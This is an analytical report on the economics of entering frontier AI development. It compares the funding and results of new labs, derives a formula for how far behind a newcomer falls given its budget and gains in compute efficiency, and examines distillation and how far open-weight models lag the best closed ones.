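Inflection AI had the best start of any new American lab of its time. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, set it up with two partners in 2022. By the middle of 2023 it had raised about $1.5 billion, more than three times Anthropic's compute bill for that year. In March 2024, Inflection said its newest model came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection had few paying customers and would have needed far more money for its next model.

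Later start-ups have raised even more before showing anything:

- **Safe Superintelligence** began in June 2024 under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. It raised $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so no public test can place it.
- **Thinking Machines Lab** raised $2 billion in July 2025, five months after Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, announced it. Its first product helps customers adapt open-weight models that other companies built. Two of its co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026.
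- **Reflection AI**, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build an open-weight frontier model. No American start-up other than OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the 51-point line by mid-July 2026.

Sutskever has argued that the gap in resources is smaller than it looks, because larger companies spend much of their compute on products and serving customers. They do, but his $3 billion would still have paid for only about four and a half months of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, with nothing left for staff. His better hope is a new training method that needs less compute, and there is no public evidence yet on whether he has one.

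Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded the French company Mistral in April 2023, and it had raised more than $3 billion by September 2025. It is now a viable business with customers, but its models are not near the frontier. On Epoch's index, its best model was about five months behind the frontier trend in July 2024 and about 18 months behind in February 2026.

### The cases side by side

In the table, a competitive model is one that came close to the best model of its time in independent tests. The scores are from the index that began in October 2026, on which the best models scored 62 or more by mid-November.

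| Newcomer | Start | Money | First competitive model | Score, late 2026 | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | $0.4 billion of compute in 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, after 3 years | First | Investors, then customers |
| xAI | March 2023 | $8.7 billion of capital expenditure by March 2025, $59 billion by September 2026 | Grok 4, after 28 months | 50 or below | Investors, then SpaceX |
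| Meta's restart | June 2025 | $72 billion in 2025 for the whole company | Muse Spark 1.1, after 13 months | 44 | Advertising |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | $5.6 million for one run, perhaps $1.6 billion of servers | R1, after 18 months | 33 | Hedge fund |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | At least $1.5 billion raised by early 2026 | Kimi K3, after 40 months | 46 | Investors |
| Z.ai | 2019 | About $620 million a year in 2025 | GLM-5.2, after 7 years | 32 | Investors |
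| MiniMax | End of 2021 | About $420 million a year in 2025 | None by July 2026 | 32 or below (open models) | Investors |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Over $3 billion raised by September 2025 | Nearest in July 2024 | 32 or below (open models) | Investors, some customers |
| Microsoft's own models | 2024 | Unknown, plus $650 million to Inflection | None by July 2026 | Unknown | Software and cloud |
| Amazon's own models | 2023 | Unknown | None by July 2026 | Unknown | Retail and cloud |
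| Inflection | 2022 | $1.5 billion raised | None before its staff left | None | Investors |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $3 billion raised by April 2025 | None shown | None | Investors |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion raised in July 2025 | None by July 2026 | Unknown | Investors |
| Reflection | 2024 | $2 billion raised in October 2025 | None by July 2026 | 32 or below (open models) | Investors |

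The cost of joining rose steeply, but by less than the raw figures suggest, because Anthropic's $433 million was one year's bill for rented computers, while xAI's $8.7 billion bought equipment that would last for years. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt data centre, each dollar spent on construction and equipment costs the owner about 20 cents a year. At that rate, xAI's hardware cost about $1.8 billion a year shortly before Grok 4, roughly four times what Anthropic had paid shortly before Claude 3 Opus. By September 2026, SpaceX had put in $59 billion, equivalent to about $12 billion a year, and still had no model in the top five.

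A newcomer that accepts being half a year or more behind can pay much less. About a year before Z.ai crossed the 51-point line, it was spending roughly $620 million a year in total. Its budget has presumably grown since, and Chinese wages are lower, but an American company of the same size would still cost a small fraction of what xAI spent.

Five of the 14 had backing from another business for at least part of the time. Three of those five, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, built a competitive model, and so did three of the nine that relied on investors or customers. A profitable parent seems to help, but 14 cases are too few to measure how much. Its clearest benefit is the chance to recover from a failure, as when Meta discarded a disappointing generation of models and started again. Inflection's founders, by contrast, looked for a buyer within two years.

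### The failures that left no accounts

These cases make entry look easier than it is, because a laboratory that runs out of money in its second year usually leaves no record, unlike public companies and start-ups with famous founders. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, published their accounts because they were doing well enough to sell shares.

Some weaker attempts are partly documented. Adept, an American start-up that raised about $415 million to build AI agents, lost its founders to Amazon in June 2024. In China, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025, less than two years after it started, and turned to selling applications. Neither company has published full accounts. Failed attempts inside large companies and governments are even harder to find, because nobody has to announce them. The six successes out of 14 are therefore not a reliable guide to a new entrant's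 odds.

### A forecast from June 2025

In June 2025, only five companies had enough compute to train frontier models and meant to build human-level AI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. That month, a contributor to an online forum predicted that joining them would become nearly impossible for any company without impressive AI work already behind it, a prediction that can be tested against these cases. The contributor estimated that a frontier training system had cost $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024 and would cost $35 billion to $45 billion in 2026.

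The cost forecast has held up well. Epoch later put the price of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, which is within the forecast range, and SpaceX's spending passed that amount in the summer of 2026. The same five companies still had the most compute at the end of 2025. No company without a strong earlier model has come close to the frontier since the forecast, although Thinking Machines and Reflection have had little more than a year to use their money.

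Moonshot and Z.ai had both released capable models before June 2025, so they do not break the rule about companies without proven work. They are still awkward cases, because the forecaster saw no contenders for frontier compute outside the five and gave a Chinese company only a tiny chance. Moonshot went on to outscore Meta, one of the five, with far less computing power. The forecast was right about who could get the compute, but much less useful for predicting who could build a model within months of the best.

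It also rated Google and OpenAI as the only certain members for 2026 and Anthropic as merely plausible. Anthropic then took first place and rented data centres from xAI, another of the five. It paid for compute with money from the customers its models attracted. Needing a model that already sells is a harder barrier for a newcomer than the price of the chips, because the companies that have one can raise the money most easily.

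## As costs fall, does the door open or does the frontier move away?

A model of a given quality gets cheaper to train every year. In 2017, training a program to recognise objects in photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. A newcomer that cannot afford to train today's frontier model could therefore wait until it can. But cheaper training also lets the leaders build something better in the meantime.

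### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this problem that starts from compute efficiency, the level of AI performance that a dollar of compute buys. Compute efficiency rises when chips deliver more operations per dollar and when better training methods get more performance out of each operation.

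A rise in compute efficiency has two effects. More organisations can afford to train a model of a given capability (the access effect), and every organisation, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose compute efficiency rises fourfold a year and some ability, such as finding serious flaws in software, takes a $1 billion training run today. In two years, a training run that produces the same ability will cost about $63 million, which many large companies could pay. In five years it will cost about $1 million, which a university department might be able to afford. But by then, a company that still spends $1 billion will get as much from it as about $1 trillion would buy today.

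Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders discover new abilities first and can keep their lead while older abilities spread. Their advantage is greatest when an ability appears suddenly once performance passes some level, because nobody else can offer it for a while. Smaller companies may have to specialise in areas where the leaders compete less.

The model has three simplifying assumptions: each organisation's budget stays constant, everyone has the same chips and methods, and nobody can use a model that somebody else trained. The first assumption to change is the constant budget, because the leaders' budgets have grown very quickly. Changing it requires an estimate of how fast compute efficiency rises.

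### How fast chips and methods improve

Chips are the easier part to measure. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023. Its other figures roughly agree. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost 3.5-fold, which implies that a dollar buys about 40 per cent more compute each year.

Estimates of the gains from better methods vary much more. The table shows five, and the last column multiplies each by 1.49 to include gains from better chips.

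| How the estimate was made | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain including chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small models retrained with old and new methods, then extrapolated | 2.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Statistical analysis of past language models | 2.8-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Prices of running open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3-fold | 4.5-fold |
| A guess in 2025 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei | 4-fold | 6-fold |
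| One writer's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, February 2026 | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) | 15-fold (3 to 75) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares the three middle estimates and notes that they agree closely. The estimates measure different things, however, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI's statistical analysis finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has halved about every eight months. The estimate from prices, in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and others, concerns the cost of running a model that has already been trained.

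The same work finds that the price of running a model that achieves a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. This helps users, but a newcomer can't assume that training costs fall as quickly, because some of the drop comes from competition, which cuts sellers' profits without making models cheaper to build.

The highest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article that gives its writer's view, not necessarily Epoch's. The estimate counts better data and the later stages of training as well as better algorithms. The article warns that all such estimates are shaky because companies rarely reveal how much compute they used, tests become too easy after a few years, and some developers tune their models to the tests. One of the writer's own statistical models assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time.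 A critic showed that without this assumption, the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than the model estimated.

Comparing two models directly avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although the two took about the same compute to train. The same Epoch AI article calculates from these and other GPT models that methods improved two- to fivefold a year.

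The lowest of the five estimates in the table is the only one based on controlled experiments. Those experiments cover small models and leave out gains from better data, so they probably understate total progress. A fourfold yearly rise in compute efficiency, including chip improvements, is therefore a cautious assumption.

### A rule for the lag

These growth rates give a formula for how far behind a newcomer will be. Let *B* be the leader's budget today, *g* the annual growth factor of that budget, and *e* the annual growth factor of compute efficiency.

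1. *L* years ago, the leader's budget was smaller by a factor of *g* for each year, so it was B ÷ gᴸ.
2. Matching the model that this budget produced is cheaper now than it was then, by a factor of *e* for each year.
3. The cost today of matching the frontier of *L* years ago is therefore:

cost = B ÷ (g × e)ᴸ

A newcomer that knows its own budget, *b*, can turn this around to find its lag:

L = ln(B ÷ b) ÷ ln(g × e)

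If *g* is 2.4, the annual growth factor of training costs up to 2023, and *e* is 4, their product is 9.6. Matching last year's frontier then costs slightly more than a tenth of the leader's budget today, so a newcomer with a tenth of that budget is about one year behind.

A developer one year behind the leader keeps that lag from growing only if it raises its budget 2.4-fold every year. If its budget stays flat, then each year its share of the leader's budget shrinks by a factor of 2.4 and its lag grows by ln 2.4 ÷ ln 9.6, or 0.39 of a year. Its models still improve, but at only about 61 per cent of the frontier's speed.

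A leading builder's research compute costs about $20 billion a year in late 2026. A newcomer spending $2 billion a year would be about a year behind. To stay about a year behind for the next three years, it would have to spend $4.8 billion, then $11.5 billion, then $27.6 billion. If it kept spending $2 billion a year, it would be about 2.2 years behind by the end of 2029.

The result depends on the growth rates, which differ between estimates:

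| Leader's spending growth (g) | Efficiency growth (e) | Lag with a tenth of the budget | Lag with a hundredth | Added lag each year on a flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 4 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 0.39 years |
| 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 0.51 years |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 0.47 years |
| 3.5 | 15 | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 0.32 years |

The lag is shortest in the last row, where progress is fastest, but this helps a newcomer only in a limited sense. In every row, a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's budget has a tenth of its computing power and the same methods. When the frontier moves quickly, that tenfold gap amounts to fewer months, but each month brings more progress.

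Z.ai's spending allows a rough check of the formula. In the first half of 2025, its annualized spending on research compute was about one-eleventh of Anthropic's for that year. If *g* is 2.4 and *e* is 4, that puts Z.ai a little over a year behind, which is longer than the seven-month average lag of Chinese models. Efficiency may be rising faster than fourfold a year, or Chinese laboratories may gain from copying, which the formula leaves out.

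Catching up is much harder than keeping pace. A newcomer that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget has to increase its spending more than fivefold every year to match the leader in three years. In the example above, its annual spending would have to rise from $2 billion to $276 billion, which is what the leader would be spending by then.

### What happens if better methods stay secret

The formula assumes that a better training method reaches everyone at once. In practice, a newcomer may learn of it months later or never.

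Getting new methods late sets a newcomer back by less than the length of the delay. If compute efficiency rises fourfold a year and better chips account for a factor of 1.49, better methods account for a factor of about 2.7. A newcomer with a tenth of the leader's budget and year-old methods is then equivalent to one with a twenty-seventh of the budget and the latest methods. It lags the leader by almost a year and a half, compared with one year if it had the latest methods. If methods take six months to spread, the delay adds less than three months to the lag.

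The newcomer is hurt more if the leaders' methods keep improving faster than its own. If efficiency rises fourfold a year for the leader but only threefold for the newcomer, the newcomer falls another 0.13 years behind each year, even if its budget stays at a tenth of the leader's.

This could happen because some methods work best in very large training runs. The clearest example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, an older design, the LSTM, needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer in a tiny training run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much in a run 30 times larger.

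*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a similar pattern with small models. Some methods, used together, gave up to 3.5 times more performance per unit of compute at every size tested. Others made the smallest models worse, and this disadvantage disappeared only as the models grew. A laboratory that can afford only small experiments might reject such a method without learning how it performs at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also suggests that some advances help only at large scale.

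Some new training methods improve efficiency less in smaller runs, which probably matters more to a university than to a serious newcomer. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a company's new methods make it about 3.3 times more efficient in a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but 2.5 times more efficient in a run a third of that size. A newcomer with billions of dollars would train on a large enough scale to get most of the benefit.

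AI that does AI research is a stronger reason to doubt that methods will spread. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson writes that the speed-up was much larger, and growing faster, than he had expected. OpenAI staff warned in *Research acceleration* that, by default, only people inside a few frontier laboratories will see this kind of progress. A newcomer can hire a researcher who remembers one important method, but it is harder to copy thousands of small improvements that a rival's AI systems found by running experiments on the rival's chips.

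### What happens if spending growth slows

The formula also assumes that the leaders keep raising their budgets at the same rate, which they can't do for long. If Anthropic's compute bill grew 2.4-fold a year, it would rise from nearly $40 billion a year to about $550 billion in three years. The company has so far committed to paying an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. It will probably sign more contracts, but its spending could grow much more slowly and still cover the existing ones.

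Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth in compute. Investors want to know whether a tenfold expansion works before paying for a thousandfold one, so they prefer to expand in stages. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer for the results of each stage.

If the leaders' budgets stopped growing, a newcomer with a flat budget would stop losing ground in computing power but would not gain any. Its lag in years would rise from 1.0 to about 1.7, because the frontier would take longer to make a tenfold advance through better chips and methods alone. But a newcomer that started with a tenth of the leader's budget and doubled its own every year would catch up in a little over three years.

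### Could modest models approach the best ones anyway?

A tenfold difference in compute never goes away in the lag formula, but its practical importance could shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best models, because additional compute brings ever smaller improvements.

Their argument concerns a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Researchers have found that loss falls along a predictable curve as compute increases:

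loss = floor + A ÷ Cᵃ

Here *C* is compute, adjusted for the quality of the methods, and *A* and *a* are constants. The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. If *a* is 0.15, close to the value in a 2022 DeepMind study, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 29 per cent of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes about 29 per cent of what is left.

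Imagine that a leader and a modest developer start with equal budgets and equally good models. The leader then raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, the modest developer keeps its spending flat, and compute efficiency rises fourfold a year for both. If their loss above the floor is 100 at the start, it changes as follows:

| Years later | Leader's loss above the floor | Modest developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
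|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 67 | 81 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 54 | 23 |
| 5 | 14 | 35 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 13 | 11 |

The gap in loss between the leader and the modest developer widens for about three and a half years and then narrows, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times more by the tenth year. It narrows because the leader has almost nothing left to gain, while the modest developer still improves quickly. Thompson, in slides also titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, applies this reasoning to a developer with $1,000 a year and reports the same rise and fall, both in loss and when he converts loss into test scores.

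A small gap in loss between two models may still make a large difference to their usefulness. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps and another in 0.1 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a single step. But on a 100-step task where any mistake is fatal, the first model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. As people give AI longer tasks, small differences in accuracy become more valuable.

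Competition between users has a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues point to trading and litigation, where a customer profits from being better than an opponent. There, even a slight advantage is worth paying for. A leader with more chips can also run more copies of its model at once, so it can do more work even if each copy is no better than a rival's.

The argument also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed body of data, and leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same loss after the first stage, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149. Diminishing returns may eventually appear in reinforcement learning too, but the formula for loss doesn't predict when.

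The meek-models argument is strongest for tasks where performance has a natural limit. Programs already recognise handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so a better one would add little value. Summarising a short document may soon reach that point too. Research, software security and running a business have no obvious limit.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, good AI will become cheap for almost everyone, but joining the frontier group will still be expensive because the best model will still cost the most to build. That model will be worth less, though, so a newcomer will have less reason to build one.

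### Why cheaper training can raise the total bill

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argued that better efficiency would probably increase spending. Many commentators predicted the opposite when DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model in January 2025, expecting AI companies to need fewer chips.

The outcome depends on how much more AI people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price halves and customers buy three times as much, total spending rises by half. If they buy only 50 per cent more, spending falls by a quarter. Better fuel economy, for example, has tended to reduce what drivers spend on fuel, but no economic law determines whether AI will follow the same pattern.

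Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect higher spending on AI. First, better methods make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a better model. Second, cheaper AI can take over work that companies now pay people to do. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the US economy, while all computing hardware made up about 0.6 per cent when Epoch made this argument, so spending on compute could grow about a hundredfold if AI replaced human labour in general.

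The record so far supports this view. Compute efficiency rose severalfold a year between 2023 and 2026, but Anthropic's compute bill still grew about fourfold a year. Such growth can end, though. Spending on ordinary computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of the US economy in 2000. By then most people who wanted a computer had one, and spending declined after the dot-com crash even though computers kept getting cheaper.

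The economist John Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* explains why entry can stay expensive in a growing market. It divides the costs that a company cannot recover if it leaves into those fixed by technology and those that companies choose to raise.

Suppose every company in a market has to build a $1 billion factory, and total sales leave enough to pay for $10 billion of factories. The market has room for ten companies, or twenty if it doubles in size. Now suppose the $1 billion goes to research instead, and a company can win customers by spending more to improve its product. When the market doubles, each company has a reason to double its research budget, because a better product now earns twice as much. The entry cost rises to $2 billion, and the market still has room for only ten companies.

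Frontier AI looks more like the second market. A builder pays for research once and can then sell the improved model to millions of customers. If efficiency rises and the leaders keep their budgets flat, newcomers catch up with today's models, but if the leaders put the savings into larger runs, the cost of matching them rises. In the lag formula, *g* and *e* are linked because a rise in efficiency gives the leaders a reason to spend more.

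Sutton's argument depends on customers wanting the best product enough to pay for it. Many evidently do, since Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when anyone could download models that were only months behind. Some customers also pay for reliability and support, so this revenue doesn't prove that the best model's quality is worth the extra money to them. If more customers decided that an older model was good enough, the leaders would find it harder to pay for larger training runs, and this barrier would weaken.

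### Did the frontier speed up in 2026?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published rare data on how fast the frontier is moving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss that the company's models reached after pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki said the company had hesitated to publish the figures because competitors can see from them where it stands.

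Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers calculate a model's loss. The model reads a text and, before each fragment, gives a probability to every possible next fragment. The researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and average the results over the text. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, falling to 0.51 at 60 per cent.

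*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses results for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI had tested on the same private sample of its own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. This means that annual growth in the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from about 2 per cent to 17 per cent.

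This looks like bad news for newcomers, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the meek-models argument, which is that extra compute with given methods should bring smaller and smaller improvements in loss. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, and Raschka notes that he would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used better methods, much larger runs or both.

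A less dramatic explanation comes from gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the loss fell quickly because the company applied a backlog of improvements to a large stock of unused computing power, and the pace should slow when the backlog runs out.

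The earlier part of the chart fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. That may have helped newcomers such as DeepSeek and xAI come close to the frontier in 2025. They had to match a base model that was hardly improving, so they could concentrate on reinforcement learning. A newcomer in 2027 may have to catch up in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

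Part of the change could also come from the measurement. OpenAI used a small sample of text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models split text into fragments. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Broader measures of ability don't show the same jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Epoch's capability index and a similar measure stayed on trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. A model could therefore improve a lot at predicting text without improving as much at finishing tasks.

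Anthropic has since published its own curve, which also shows loss falling over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Figures from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different training data and split text differently.

The chart therefore shows that pretraining at OpenAI sped up in 2026, but not that newcomers fell further behind. To tell whether they did, outsiders would need the same measurement for models from Moonshot, Meta or SpaceX. If the speedup came from larger training runs, a newcomer could match it with enough money, but if it came from AI systems improving OpenAI's own methods, a newcomer with the same chips would still be behind.

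## Can a newcomer keep up by copying?

Chinese laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' research budget usually trail them by less than the one year that the lag formula predicts, and copying may be part of the reason.

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined how much of the gap laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could close. These laboratories can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the answers of the leaders' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller laboratory more than the larger one.

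### Inventing and reproducing methods

A shortage of chips pushes laboratories to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, devised a way to cut the memory a model needs while it answers, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. A small laboratory also risks less money when it tries an untested design than a company whose final training run costs a billion dollars.

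But the leaders can test more ideas, and they pay researchers more. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, reasoning models and much of the work on how performance grows with compute. Epoch AI therefore expects the richer laboratories to find better methods faster. These examples don't prove that compute was the reason, because some of the ideas may have needed little of it. DeepSeek published its two methods, so its larger rivals could use them too.

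Reproducing a known result is easier than achieving it first. Academics who knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came close to matching it within seven months. Their program, RoseTTAFold, used roughly half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored about 80 on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. However, GPT-4 took about 7,000 times as much compute as AlphaFold 2, so this case is weak evidence about whether a small team could reproduce a frontier language model.

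DeepSeek's R1 is a closer comparison. Epoch estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1, the model it roughly matched, took ten times as many. If the guess is right, a follower did overcome a tenfold gap in training compute, at least on mathematics and coding tests. R1 came just after reasoning models were invented, when every laboratory could make easy gains.

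A follower also loses time. Even if it understood a new method on the day a rival released it, a new training run might take three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Researchers first used the word for a richer version, in which the developer's model also learns the probability the stronger model gave to every possible next fragment of text. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

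DeepSeek showed how well this can work. It collected 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and used them to train several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. The examples came to about four billion tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
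|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students are smaller relative to R1 than the first column suggests. R1 uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text, but it has 671 billion in total, about twenty times as many as the largest student. For a small model, copying R1's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning without R1's answers, the model scored only 47 per cent on AIME.

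The saving depends heavily on the test. Epoch finds that distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. It therefore looked for evidence from broader sets of tests:

- **Olmo 3**, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did better than the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of the method, so it saved at most a factor of six.
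- **OpenAI's "mini" models** probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch's "weak guess" is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation made each research dollar three to five times as effective, a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year would perform like one that spends $6 billion to $10 billion. The leaders spend about $20 billion, so under the lag formula the laboratory would be four to six months behind them instead of a year.

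The evidence that a newcomer can keep up by copying is thin. One example measures savings in text and another in parameters, and neither is easy to convert into compute. In the DeepSeek and OpenAI examples, the company that ran the distillation also owned the teacher model, so it could collect as many answers as it liked. None of the examples measures how much a rival gains by copying a frontier model from outside. Distillation also transfers only abilities that the teacher already has, so a newcomer would need something else to take the lead.

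### How far behind are the followers?

The most recent measurement puts the best open-weight model three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each open-weight model's score on an index built for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's new Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

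Government testers have found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was released in June, about six months after GPT-5.2.

CAISI's results also suggest why estimates differ. On GPQA, whose questions are public, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found the same pattern, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Customers' own work is more like a private test, because developers can't prepare for it.

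Software security is the best-studied single skill. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months. The table below compares this estimate with others, some from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research.

| Measurement | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, average | 3 months |
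| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026, security only | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, security only | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

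Converting test scores into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's four-month average corresponds to a gap of eight points on its index. But Epoch also reports that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at security tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four.

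There is no clear sign that the lag is growing. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but AISI's estimate for security fell from an earlier range of six to ten months. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in November. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's view that Chinese models are losing ground. CAISI bases this on its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model DeepSeek rated more highly.

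### Starting from an open-weight model

A newcomer can also download a model and improve it, which skips the first stage of training, including collecting the text. DeepSeek's distillation experiment did this with the Qwen models, which Alibaba had already trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as many as DeepSeek added.

Copying saves less money than it might seem to. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. If H100s ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed and cost $1.70 an hour each, the chip time would cost about $7 million.

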